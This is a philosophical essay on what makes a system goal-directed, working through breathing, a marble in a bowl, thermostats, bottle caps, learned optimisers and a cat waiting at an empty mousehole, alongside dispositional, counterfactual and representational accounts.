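Hendrickx's main counterexample is ordinary breathing. Sensors in the brainstem and near major arteries monitor gases in the blood, especially carbon dioxide. A control centre in the brainstem adjusts the depth and rhythm of breathing to maintain the oxygen supply. After hard exercise these adjustments may not be enough, so the person feels out of breath and begins to breathe deliberately, which also involves the motor cortex.

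A person can therefore take over her breathing at almost any moment, and will do so if it begins to fail. If such readiness to intervene makes the coasting driver an agent, it should also make a person an agent with every breath. She would apparently be acting even when asleep, since trouble with breathing can wake her. Yet philosophers on both sides of the dispute use ordinary breathing as a standard example of something that merely happens.

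Di Nucci and Levy have each suggested that control over automatic processes such as breathing and blinking is too limited to count, because nobody can hold their breath or avoid blinking forever. Hendrickx replies that nobody can hold an arm in the air forever either. Some automatic processes also allow more control than breathing does. Patients with a fear of swallowing, for example, can avoid it for long periods. Requiring agents to be aware of their ability to intervene doesn't help. Explicit awareness is too strict a requirement, since a driver changing gear rarely thinks about what she would do if the gear stuck, and tacit awareness is present in breathing too.

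This is a good objection to treating readiness as sufficient for action, but a weaker one to the dispositional account of goals. A person can have the goal of getting enough air while her brainstem controls her breathing, just as a homeowner can want a warm house while the thermostat runs the furnace. In both cases, the person and the automatic system have roughly the same goal state, and the person acts only when the automatic system falls short.

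In another counterexample, the second control system is a different person. A physiotherapist moves a patient's arm up and down, holding it loosely enough that he could intervene and stop her. He knows exactly what is happening, so he also meets Di Nucci's condition about knowledge. But she is moving the arm, and her lifting doesn't become his action even if he intends his arm to move.

Suppose a therapist is lifting a patient's arm and lets go halfway through. One patient lets his arm drop, while another finishes the movement because he wants his shoulder to recover. Until she let go, both arms moved in the same way and both patients could have stopped her. Only the second patient was disposed to complete the movement, so it is reasonable to say that he shared her goal even while she was doing all the lifting.

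Kelley explains why sharing a goal is not enough for control. In his example, a man intends to kick, and a mind-reading doctor immediately taps his knee with a hammer to fulfil that intention. The man gets the kick he intended, and the doctor's skill means this is no accident, but the explanation lies mostly with the doctor. If the man had known about the doctor and used the tap as a means of kicking, he would have had some control too. A patient who arranges for a physiotherapist to move his arm could have similar indirect control.

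### Whether the driver is really inactive

Hendrickx concludes that people control a movement only when they intervene in it, and that they constantly make small interventions. This proposal draws on work by Wayne Wu, Denis Buehler and Chandra Sripada. Wu argues that acting requires attention, because the agent always has many ways to continue and must select one. Buehler studies the executive system, which coordinates other mental processes and directs attention. Sripada describes decisions about how to continue, made over a few hundred milliseconds.

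On this view, the coasting driver is busy watching the road, judging her speed and repeatedly deciding to leave the controls alone. Hendrickx says that if she closed her eyes or became absorbed in remembering an argument at work, she would no longer be in control or acting. If Hendrickx is right, Frankfurt's driver is inactive only in that he has no effect on the car.

This is better supported for breathing than for driving. Researchers have measured motor cortex activity during voluntary breaths and found that it continues after the breath has begun. For the driver, Hendrickx relies on a plausible description of an imagined case. Watching the road also makes no difference to the car's course, so it is odd to call it an intervention. It seems instead to keep the driver ready to intervene. The indifferent passenger may watch just as closely and decide just as often to leave his pedal alone,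 but he still differs from the driver in what he would do if the car missed the turning.

A driver can be truly inactive for a moment, such as when she shuts her eyes to sneeze. Hendrickx may be right that the driver isn't controlling the car during that moment, but she still has the goal of getting home. So having a goal doesn't require continuous activity, even if control does.

### The person's goals and her body's

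Frankfurt needed a way to distinguish a person's own guidance from guidance by mechanisms inside her, and Kelley thinks he never fully provided one. Kelley requires an aim, which is a representation of the movement as something to bring about. The aim must belong to the person and not to a subsystem. A pianist may be unaware of the detailed motor representation that guides one of her fingers, but that representation can count as hers because it serves her intention to play the piece. Kelley admits that the notion of belonging needs more work. Buehler answers that the executive system's control counts as the agent's because of how it integrates the other systems.

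The brainstem's regulation of breathing does not depend on the person's intentions in this way. According to Hendrickx, the brainstem and spinal cord can produce ordinary breathing by themselves. A steady supply of oxygen is therefore poor evidence of what the person wants, even if she does want it. If the steadiness expresses a goal at all, that goal belongs primarily to the subsystem.

When the person's goal and the subsystem's goal lead to the same result, an observer may be unable to tell whose goal is being served. The two goals conflict when a swimmer holds her breath underwater. She keeps her chest muscles still while her brainstem signals them to breathe in, and if she stays down long enough, the reflex overrides her.

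## A marble in a bowl and a motor that imitates it

A marble at the bottom of a bowl is as inactive as a thermostat's heater in a warm room, but if someone pushes it up the side in any direction, it rolls back down. On the dispositional account, this tendency seems enough to give the marble a goal, yet hardly anyone thinks marbles have goals. Many physical systems settle into an equilibrium and return to it after a disturbance, so critics charge that, on this account, goals are almost everywhere. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem.

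The problem even affects the unplugged heater. If it is 20 degrees outside and someone warms the room with candles, the room will cool back to 20 once the candles are out. The room has this disposition as long as the weather lasts, and the thermostat plays no part in it.

### Plasticity and persistence

Tugby uses a falcon to illustrate plasticity and persistence, the two traditional marks of goal-directed behaviour. The falcon is *plastic* because it will fly towards its prey from anywhere in a field, and *persistent* because it adjusts its flight when the prey moves. To count as persistent, a system only has to compensate for disturbances within a certain range.

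Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel each made these ideas precise in a different way. Braithwaite defined plasticity by counting the sets of surrounding conditions under which a system, starting from a given state, would reach the goal. He called the collection of these sets the *variancy*, and the behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member. The marble's behaviour is plastic because it would reach the bottom under many different combinations of nudges and gusts.

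Sommerhoff's definition relies on *directive correlation*. In a heated room, for example, the weather affects both how fast the room loses heat and, through the thermostat, how much heat the heater gives. Each rate of heat loss requires a different output to keep the room near the setpoint, and the thermostat matches the output to the loss. In general, a response is directively correlated with a circumstance if some earlier variable influences both, and if the two stay matched over a range of that variable's values so that the goal state results.

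Nagel divided the system into parts. A change in one part would by itself take the system out of its goal state, but the other parts change too and cancel the effect. His example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and both rates change when the animal drinks or sweats.

Nagel saw that a marble might pass this test. According to Okasha, he followed Sommerhoff in adding a requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude it. The variables that govern the system must be independent, so that, within limits, any value of one can occur at the same time as any value of the others. Without the body's controls, a kidney could work quickly or slowly at any level of water in the blood. But the marble's position fixes the force that pushes it back.

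Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, devised measures of persistence and plasticity. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance something is to move towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by how much the length of its path grows with its starting distance, compared with a straight line. They applied the measures to bacteria swimming towards a chemical and to a person following a gradient of heat, and found that the two properties are partly independent. They were right not to set a threshold for being goal-directed, because a marble in thick oil, which rolls straight back without overshooting, would get perfect marks on both.

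### Two systems with one equation

Let x be the marble's distance from the bottom of the bowl, x' its velocity and x'' its acceleration. For small displacements, gravity pulls the marble back with a force proportional to x, and friction resists with a force roughly proportional to its speed. If we ignore the marble's spin, Newton's second law gives:

mx'' = −kx − bx'

Here m is the marble's mass and b is the strength of the friction. The constant k equals mg/r, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the radius of the bowl's curve.

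Now imagine a carriage of the same mass on a level, frictionless track. It has a battery, a motor and a sensor that measures its distance x from a mark. Its program works out the speed from successive readings and tells the motor to push with a force of −kx − bx', using the same k and b. The carriage therefore obeys the same equation. If someone also pushes the marble or the carriage with a force f, which can vary over time in any way, the equation for each becomes:

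mx'' = −kx − bx' + f

This equation has only one solution for a given starting position, starting velocity and series of pushes, so the marble and the carriage move identically if they start alike and receive the same pushes. Psychologists use disturbances to find out what a person is controlling, but an observer could not use any push within this range to find out which of these two systems has the motor.

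A steady push f moves both systems to a distance of f/k from the centre and holds them there, much as a cold day kept the thermostat's room at 19 degrees instead of 20. Tilting the table by a small angle θ, in radians, also moves both systems by the same distance. The lowest point of the bowl moves by rθ, and the marble settles there. Gravity pulls the carriage along its track with a force of mgθ, so the carriage settles at a distance of mgθ/k, which is also rθ.

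Other interventions do separate them:

| Intervention | Marble | Carriage |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Returns as before | Stops returning |
| Freezing the sensor's reading while x is 3 cm | Has no sensor | Keeps pushing in the same direction, past the mark |
| Changing the stored target | Has none, so someone must move or reshape the bowl | Settles at the new target |
| Moving everything to the Moon | Returns more slowly | Returns as before |
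| Putting a wall across the path | Stops at the wall | Stops at the wall |

The wall doesn't distinguish the marble from the carriage because the carriage's program has no alternative route. Both systems are plastic in that they can start from different places, but neither can find another way to the centre.

The marble and the carriage behave differently on the Moon because weaker gravity makes the marble's k smaller. But this difference does little to explain why the carriage might have a goal. A weight held between two springs, with some friction, can obey the same equation and would behave like the carriage both on the Moon and on a tilted table, but it has no sensor, battery or stored target. Only interventions on the carriage's own parts distinguish it from the weight.

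It is more natural to treat the results as evidence of inner structure than as further dispositions. They show that the carriage's return depends on a sensor, a supply of energy and a target, each of which someone can change separately. One could describe the results as dispositions, since the carriage is disposed to stop returning if someone cuts its power. But these dispositions concern changes to the system itself, which the dispositional account has to set aside to exclude the unplugged heater.

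### Whether independence excludes the marble

Bedau points out that Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. He tests several readings on pendulums, which also return to rest after a push. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because gravity and the local temperature both affect how it swings. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes this pendulum but includes one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood.

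One could instead require the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing forces. This excludes most systems that work, since a working system makes the two balance. Nagel's later version therefore allows a balance that the system itself brings about. His example is a governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine using spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up. If someone disconnects the governor, the laws of nature allow any spread of the arms at any engine speed. Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl. If someone shatters it, displacing the marble no longer produces a force that pushes it back.

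This reply works against Nagel's wording, but the two cases are not quite alike. Disconnecting the governor from the engine removes only the link between them. The engine still runs, and the governor's arms still spread when they spin. The bowl has no such link, because the slope itself pushes the marble back. In the carriage, someone could cut the wire from the sensor to the motor and leave both working.

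This suggests that a better condition would require a signal about the disturbance to control energy from a separate source. The marble returns using energy it gained when the push lifted it up the side. The carriage uses its sensor's signal to control energy from a battery, and a thermostat uses temperature to control fuel. To show that complexity is not enough, Bedau imagines a pendulum with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. He is right that these additions give the pendulum no goal, but it doesn't meet the condition either, because nothing in it measures the position of the bob and adjusts the magnet accordingly.

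A sensor matters because it can be wrong. A stuck sensor can drive the carriage away from its target, just as a nearby candle can make a thermostat read too high. The marble can't have this kind of error because its actual position determines the force on it. The account is still dispositional with the condition added, but it now requires a certain kind of mechanism as well as a pattern of returning. It doesn't yet require any part of the mechanism to represent the target.

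### Accepting that the marble has a goal

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed. Under their field theory, a goal-directed thing is inside a larger field that guides it. Gravity guides the ball in the bowl, the sound of a ship guides a torpedo, and the Milky Way guides a dung beetle as it rolls its dung ball away from the pile in a straight line. Because the field is present wherever the thing goes, the thing can start from anywhere and recover from errors. Hurricanes also count as goal-directed, since they restore their own structure as they grow over a warm ocean.

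However, they hold that these things are goal-directed to very different degrees. The degree depends on how many nested levels of guidance a thing contains and how many such systems operate side by side. The ball contains none. The beetle has separate systems for navigating, avoiding obstacles, responding to smells and regulating its body. McShea and Babcock consider it an advantage of this view that biologists could study how complex goal-directedness developed from simpler kinds, instead of assuming that it appeared when life began.

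The motorised carriage would presumably score a little higher than the marble on this scale because it has more working parts. If so, field theory also uses inner organisation to distinguish two systems that respond identically to every push.

Nagel worried that if nearly everything were goal-directed, the concept would be superfluous. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree partly answers this worry. Everything has a temperature, but it is still useful to know which things are hot. Nagel was also less certain about where the boundary lies than his definitions suggest. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel noted that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. They changed their minds as physics improved, and Nagel left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. If people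 deny that the marble has a goal only because gravity explains its movement simply, their intuition is weak evidence against the dispositional account.

Bedau's objection about malfunctions is harder to answer. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but its sensor reads five degrees too low. Its output is k(20 − (T − 5)), which equals k(25 − T), so it behaves exactly like a working thermostat set to 25. If a system's goal depends only on how it responds to disturbances, both thermostats have the goal of keeping the room at 25 degrees. The owner of the faulty one would say its goal is 20 degrees and it is failing to reach it. For the owner to be right, the goal must also depend on the dial setting or the owner's purposes.

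### Whether someone has to benefit

*Living systems are targeted* (2025) challenges field theory and classifies it among the theories that explain the ends of living beings without appealing to norms. Bedau had already argued that such theories leave out value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but an ordinary marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything.

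Bedau imagines an animal whose sense of balance depends on an organ like a marble in a bowl, and people who test how stable various surfaces are by placing a marble in a bowl on them. The marble moves exactly as it did before, but is now part of a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that greater complexity can't explain the change, because a marble-like system could also be part of a complicated solar system that has no goals.

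For Bedau, a behaviour has value if it benefits something with interests of its own. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs water to continue. On this view, goals don't depend on what people care about. Undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

Bedau's examples support a conclusion about functions better than one about goals. The marble in the balance organ has acquired a function, but the goal of staying upright belongs to the animal. Bedau says only that the organ and the instrument are at least parts of goal-directed systems. Some goals also seem to benefit no one. A homing torpedo left over from a war might chase a passing ship, and it would still be trying to hit the ship in the same sense as during the war. Bedau could reply that it has this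 goal only because its makers once expected to benefit. But this reply has the same problem as appeals to a designer's intentions, since a torpedo could also come together by accident.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama base norms on the fact that an organism maintains itself, so that things can go well or badly for it. Their account therefore needs no separate theory of value. They understand goals as temporary *attractors*, states that a system tends towards from many nearby states. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor too, but neither the marble nor a thermostat does anything to keep itself in existence, so the theory would probably exclude both.

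### Returning to a small set of states

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* counts the marble as an optimising system, a broader category than things with goals. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations into a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. For example, a program can find the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate midway, the program still arrives at the same answer. A ball in a valley is a weak optimising system. A satellite isn't one, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

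Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. This system copes with more disturbances, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It is also fragile in new ways. Cutting a wire could disable it, and reversing a sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a tiny change gives it a different target while it remains an optimising system.

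The motorised carriage is no better than the marble at dealing with pushes or walls, but it is much easier to retarget. Being easy to retarget is good evidence that a system has a stored target, but it would be a poor requirement for having a goal, because a tree or a person may be very hard to retarget. Flint notes that changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genetic code in all its cells at once.

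### The bottle cap

Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* discusses a different kind of definition, under which a system optimises for something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or behaved randomly. A bottle cap then counts as optimising for water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. Filan credits this example to Abram Demski. Since one could exclude the cap for being so simple, Filan adds the example of his liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, yet it isn't optimising his bank balance.

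In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan uses Frankfurt's idle interveners to find optimisers that fail the same test. A thermostat with a backup could be one. If the backup would take over as soon as the first thermostat stopped, the room would be no colder without the first thermostat, even though it is the one controlling the temperature.

Like the silent heater, the cap contributes to a stable situation without acting. But if some water gets out, the cap does nothing to bring it back, whereas a thermostat warms a room that has become too cold. Flint excludes the cap for this reason. A reader of Filan's post imagined a super-intelligent cap with manufacturing arms that was dedicated to staying on its bottle. On a quiet shelf it might look like any other cap, but it would stay on in far more circumstances. The bottle cap is therefore a good counterexample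 to a test based on what would happen without the system, but not to one based on how the system would respond to a disturbance.

Filan instead concludes that a definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system, ideally so that someone could identify an optimiser without running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that achieved this.

### Searching for the best option

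*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses the bottle cap and defines an optimiser by its inner structure. An optimiser must search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, the cap's designer was an optimiser but the cap is not. The paper uses "goal" to mean what a system optimises for, and it distinguishes the objective a system uses in its search from its *behavioural objective*, the one its behaviour appears to serve. Even a brick has a trivial behavioural objective, which is to behave like a brick.

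Neither the marble nor the motorised carriage searches, since the carriage calculates one push from a fixed formula. A thermostat also fails this test. Hubinger and colleagues accept similar results in biology. They say that most organisms, including plants, follow rules that evolution selected and are not trying to achieve anything.

Suppose a third system, another carriage, considers many possible pushes before each movement, predicts their effects, and chooses the one that scores best on a stored measure of distance, speed and effort. Control engineers have shown that, for a standard measure of this kind, the best push is proportional to displacement and speed. If the marble is in thick enough oil, one can choose the weights in the measure so that the searching carriage moves exactly like the marble and the simple carriage. Yet only the searching carriage would have a goal in Hubinger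 and colleagues' sense.

That is too strict as an account of goals in general, since it implies that a homing torpedo that steers by feedback has no goal. But Hubinger and colleagues had a reason to single out search. They were trying to identify a possible danger in trained AI systems, and they expect an optimiser to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar conditions because it works out its behaviour from that objective. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having a coherent objective.

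If the searching carriage could leave its track and had an accurate map, its search could find a way around the wall. The simple carriage would keep pressing against the wall until its battery ran out.

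## A cat waiting at an empty mousehole

A cat crouches in front of a mousehole all afternoon, but no mouse comes out. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used this example in 1963 against theories that define goals by patterns of behaviour. A thermostat in a warm room and a driver coasting downhill do nothing because no correction is needed. But the cat has not caught a mouse and may never catch one, yet it seems clear that it is trying to.

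### No success to observe

The output account requires a record of success, and a cat that spends the afternoon at an empty mousehole doesn't produce one. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called such theories "trial and success" theories and complained that they ignore behaviour aimed at goals that nobody reaches. This is the problem of *goal failure*. Tugby mentions a homing missile that misses because its target releases decoys, and scientists who search for an element that doesn't exist. The scientists have no alternative routes to a nonexistent element, so plasticity can't be what makes finding it their goal.

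Negative feedback doesn't solve the problem either. A torpedo steers by signals from a ship, but a cat at an empty mousehole receives none from a mouse. A thermostat avoids this difficulty only because it senses the room, which is there even when the temperature is wrong.

Scheffler saw that R. B. Braithwaite, whose theory he was criticising, could drop the requirement of success. But the cat has not achieved a great many things, and its crouch fits the goal of catching a bird as well as that of catching a mouse. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals". A defender of the output account could point out that this cat has caught mice after crouching at holes before. But a kitten at its first mousehole has no such record, and an older cat may have crouched the same way before catching birds.

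Tugby suspects that his baby son has sometimes cried at night while both parents were too deeply asleep to hear. The baby might have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and presumably there was a fact about which it was, even though nobody found out. But if goals consist in behaviour and the behaviour fits all three, the problem is more than a lack of evidence, because nothing makes one of them his goal.

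### What the cat would do if a mouse appeared

An obvious repair is to appeal to counterfactuals. As Tugby formulates it, the cat's crouch is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to come out of the hole, the cat would catch it by persistent means. Persistent means include chasing the mouse if it runs. This repair gives up the output account for a version of the dispositional account that defines the disposition by what would happen.

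Scheffler had a reply to this too. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so by the same reasoning it is crouching at the mousehole to get cream.

Further counterfactuals can distinguish these goals. The cat would have moved to another hole if it had seen the mouse leave by it, but would have stayed where it was if it had watched its owner pour away the last of the cream. The interpretive account leads to the same conclusion, because someone who treated the cat as wanting cream would expect it to wait by the fridge. These tests may not distinguish mice from voles, but perhaps the cat's goal is no more specific than catching a small animal.

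The cat is disposed to pursue cream as well as mice, but only its disposition to pursue mice explains why it is crouching at the hole. A dispositional account of goals therefore has to identify which disposition is producing the current behaviour, because not everything a system is disposed to pursue is the goal of what it is doing now.

### Finks, masks and mimics

Even the counterfactual about the mouse can give the wrong answer. Tugby argues that attempts to define goals by counterfactuals fail in the same ways as attempts to define dispositions by them. According to the simple analysis of dispositions, a fragile thing is just one that would break if someone struck it.

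C. B. Martin's 1994 counterexample is a live wire. On the simple analysis, a wire is live if current would flow from it into any conductor that touched it. Martin imagined connecting the wire to a machine that cuts the power at the instant of contact. No current would flow, yet the wire is live until something touches it. Something that removes a disposition at the moment of testing is called a *fink*. Lewis (1997) points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that an ordinary fast circuit breaker could be the machine if the question is whether enough current would flow for long enough to electrocute someone.

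In Tugby's version of the cat example, the fink is the cat's owner, who would offer it some salmon just as the mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse and not catch it, even though it had been waiting for a mouse until then. Tugby also adapts another of Scheffler's examples, a dog that is trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. In this version it is freezing outside, so if the door opened, the dog would feel the cold and stay where it was. The counterfactual therefore wrongly suggests that the dog was pawing at the door in order to stay in the cave.

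A *mask*, or antidote, prevents the result while leaving the disposition in place. The philosopher Alexander Bird gave the example of a uranium pile above its critical mass, which is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction. Boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, without changing the uranium's own properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the more familiar example of a fragile glass inside protective packing. A transparent screen across the mousehole would mask the cat's disposition, because the cat would pounce and hit the screen. One could handle the screen case by requiring only that the cat would pursue the mouse, just as a heater that is too weak for the weather can still have the goal of warming the room. This doesn't help with the salmon, because the distracted cat wouldn't begin a chase.

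A *mimic* produces the result without the disposition. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it. A person who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile.

Douglas Ehring had already described a similar case about goals, in which a bird of prey systematically misses its mark and usually only wounds its prey. The bird behaves as if it were trying to wound, although its real goal is to kill. Tugby says we can treat this as mimicry, or as masking if unusual shadows keep disorienting the bird. But Ehring simply stipulates that the bird's goal is to kill. If the bird would strike again whenever it could, it is disposed to correct its failures, so it can count as trying to kill on the dispositional account. If it would always leave the wounded animal alone,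 something else has to make killing its goal, such as a state of its brain. The thermostat whose sensor reads too low raises the same difficulty.

Tugby suggests that the bowl of cream is also a case of mimicry. The comparison with the dish is imperfect because the dish is not fragile, whereas the cat is disposed to go after cream. A better definition of dispositions would not solve Scheffler's problem of determining which of the cat's dispositions its crouch belongs to.

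### Lewis's repaired analysis

Lewis thought that counterfactuals could still define dispositions if one chose them more carefully. He assumed that every disposition has a *causal basis*, a property that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. For a glass, this might be its molecular structure. The basis has to be *intrinsic*, meaning that it belongs to the thing itself and does not depend on the surroundings. In slightly simplified form, his analysis is:

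A thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if it underwent the stimulus and kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response.

Lewis illustrates the need for this with a sorcerer who takes a liking to a fragile glass. If anyone strikes it, the sorcerer will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough. The glass would not break, but it is exactly like the other glasses from its production line, so Lewis concludes that it is just as fragile. His analysis gives the same result, because the glass would break if someone struck it and it kept its structure.

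He also considered holding the glass's whole intrinsic character fixed, but a glass that did not change at all could not bend or vibrate, so it could not break. In the full version of the analysis, B must also include every intrinsic property of the thing that is needed to cause the response. Otherwise a glass with only half of the necessary structure would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half.

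On this analysis, whether the cat has the goal of catching a mouse depends on whether it would catch one that appeared if it kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough. The salmon no longer matters, because we have to imagine a cat that stays interested in the mouse. Holding this interest fixed need not make the definition of the cat's goal circular. Lewis's formula requires only that there be some suitable property, which doesn't have to be described as an interest in anything and could be a pattern of activity in the cat's brain.

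Masks and mimics are still a problem. The uranium keeps all its properties while the boron rods prevent the reaction. The styrofoam dish keeps the structure that produces the sound, which is one of the causes of its destruction. Lewis replied that such cases bear on particular concepts, not on dispositions in general. A poison, for instance, is something that kills if a person swallows it without its antidote. Fragile things break by a fairly direct process that doesn't involve an angry bystander. Other concepts allow indirect processes. HIV is a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

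The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a tension in this reply. If the glass in its packing is disposed to break only when someone strikes it without the packing, it lacks a disposition that an identical unpacked glass has. But Lewis assumed in his argument about the sorcerer that identical things have the same dispositions. In *Improving Bird's Antidotes*, Choi (2003) argues that examples like the boron rods succeed against the conditional analysis if we assume that dispositions are intrinsic. Someone who rejects that assumption can keep even the simple analysis.

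The assumption is hard to reject for goals. Suppose two identical cats are crouching at identical holes, and one cat's owner has salmon ready in the next room. It would be strange to say that only the other cat is waiting for a mouse.

### "Unless something prevents it"

One could also list each possible interference, saying that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no salmon, no screen across the hole and so on, but the list would never end. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered a general condition that there be no obstacles, counting the absence of something essential as an obstacle too.

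It is hard to say what counts as an obstacle. If an obstacle is anything that would prevent the cat from catching the mouse, the analysis amounts only to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is also true of a doorstop. Specifying "ideal conditions" has much the same problem, because we can't decide whether warm weather is ideal for the dog in the cave unless we already know that the dog wants to get out.

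In conversation, people understand "unless something prevents it" because they have a rough idea of what kinds of interference the speaker means. But they often get that idea from already knowing the goal, so it can't help define the goal.

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, proposed a definition that does not need to exclude interference. They hold that something is disposed to respond in a certain way to a condition if it would respond that way in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which the condition holds, where each case specifies everything causally relevant. A fragile glass would break in many of the cases in which someone strikes it, even though a sorcerer or packing protects it in a few, while a steel bar would break in very few. The definition also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, since it would break in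 a larger proportion of cases.

The proposal can handle the salmon case because a mouse could come out of the hole in many ways, and in most of them nobody offers the cat salmon at that moment. It also allows goals to come in degrees, since one cat might chase the mouse in more of these scenarios than another.

However, it is unclear how to measure the proportion. There are infinitely many possible scenarios with salmon and infinitely many without it, and counting does not show which group is larger. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. One would have to give some scenarios more weight than others, and it is hard to see how to do this without being arbitrary.

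Even with a good measure, the proposal would help only with interference that is uncommon among the possible cases. Ehring's bird wounds its prey nearly every time, and the cat would go after cream in most scenarios with cream. Still, the proposal suggests a sensible way to collect evidence about a goal, by testing the system under many conditions and not relying too much on any single result.

### Goal-directedness as a real property

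These counterexamples rely on our judging that the cat has a disposition to catch mice even when the counterfactual is false, so they don't show that it lacks one. Martin, George Molnar, Stephen Mumford and others concluded that dispositions are real properties, which they often call *powers*, that do not reduce to counterfactuals. On this view, a fragile glass would usually break if someone struck it because it is fragile, and a fink or a mask stops it from showing its fragility. Tugby explores the same idea for goals.

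Tugby supports it by asking what makes the counterfactuals true. Why would the trapped dog leave if the door opened? The natural answer is that it wants to get out. This suggests that the goal explains the counterfactual, not the reverse. But someone who hopes to explain goals in other terms could cite the state of the dog's brain and muscles, much as Lewis cites the structure of the glass. Tugby's question shows that counterfactuals need a basis, but not that the basis has to be irreducibly goal-directed.

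Tugby draws on Nick Kroll's theory that having a disposition means being in a state directed at an end. When something activates the disposition, either the end comes about immediately or a process begins that would reach it if nothing interfered. On this theory, a decoy that leads a missile astray interrupts such a process.

The empty mousehole is harder to describe in this way. Nothing interrupts the cat, and it could crouch there for the rest of its life without catching anything. If the missing mouse counts as an interruption, then anything that prevents success may count as one too. This problem is less serious for Kroll than for someone trying to define goals by counterfactuals, because he takes directedness as basic. Still, imagining the crouch continuing without interruption won't tell us what the cat's goal is.

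Realism about powers doesn't by itself solve the problem of the cream either, because the cat has powers to pursue both cream and mice. Tugby distinguishes the latent goal-directedness of a missile in its storage bay from the active goal-directedness of a missile in flight. Presumably the cat's power to catch mice is active and its power to pursue cream is latent. This seems right, but it is right because the power to catch mice is producing the crouch and the power to pursue cream isn't. So a realist also has to look at what causes the behaviour.

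David Armstrong raised a different worry, that an unexercised power "points to a thing that does not exist". Tugby answers that powers are directed at types of event rather than particular events. A cube of salt that stays dry forever is still directed at dissolving in general. Similarly, the cat's crouch can be directed at catching a mouse without being directed at any particular mouse. Tugby is a Platonist about these types: he thinks they exist even if nothing of the type ever happens. Many people who believe in powers reject this further claim.

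### An inner state that fixes the goal

Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that a feedback system is guided by an inner representation of its target, not by signals from the target. On this view, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse, even if the hole is empty, because something in its brain represents a mouse and guides its crouching. The cat may also remember cream, but that memory is not guiding what it does now.

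Adams thought that even a thermostat has such a representation, in the position of its dial. Woodfield regarded such talk as a metaphor. A person can read the dial, but that makes it a representation for the person, and Adams needs it to be one for the thermostat. Tugby adds that representing something nonexistent seems to require *intentionality*, the property thoughts have of being about things. Many philosophers regard intentionality as distinctive of minds. If it turns out to involve goals, using it to explain goals would be circular.

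Representationalists could accept that thermostats have no goals and apply their account only to animals and more complex machines, but then they would no longer have a single account of the thermostat and the cat. They could instead require less of a representation, but whether a thermostat's dial would then qualify depends on what makes a state a representation, which is a separate dispute.

A cat can represent a mouse without having the goal of catching it. A well-fed cat may remember that a mouse ran into the hole and take no interest in it. A representation gives a system a goal only if it guides the system towards what it represents, and this guidance must consist at least partly in dispositions to act. The representational account must therefore include dispositions, even if it is right that dispositions alone are not enough.

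### Goals that are impossible to achieve

Ehring imagined a man whose goal is to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Since the laws of physics rule this out, nothing seems to have the power to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether there can be powers to do the impossible. Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan accept dispositions with impossible results, but Barbara Vetter, who ties powers closely to what is possible, rejects such dispositions.

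Tugby's Platonism allows for Smith's goal, because travelling faster than light could be a type even though nothing can ever be an example of it. He finds it harder to believe in types that are logically impossible. For centuries people tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved this impossible in 1882. Tugby suggests that if there are goals like this, they may involve a separate kind of goal-directedness that does not depend on a power to achieve the goal. The representational account can explain such goals more easily, since people can think about squaring the circle.

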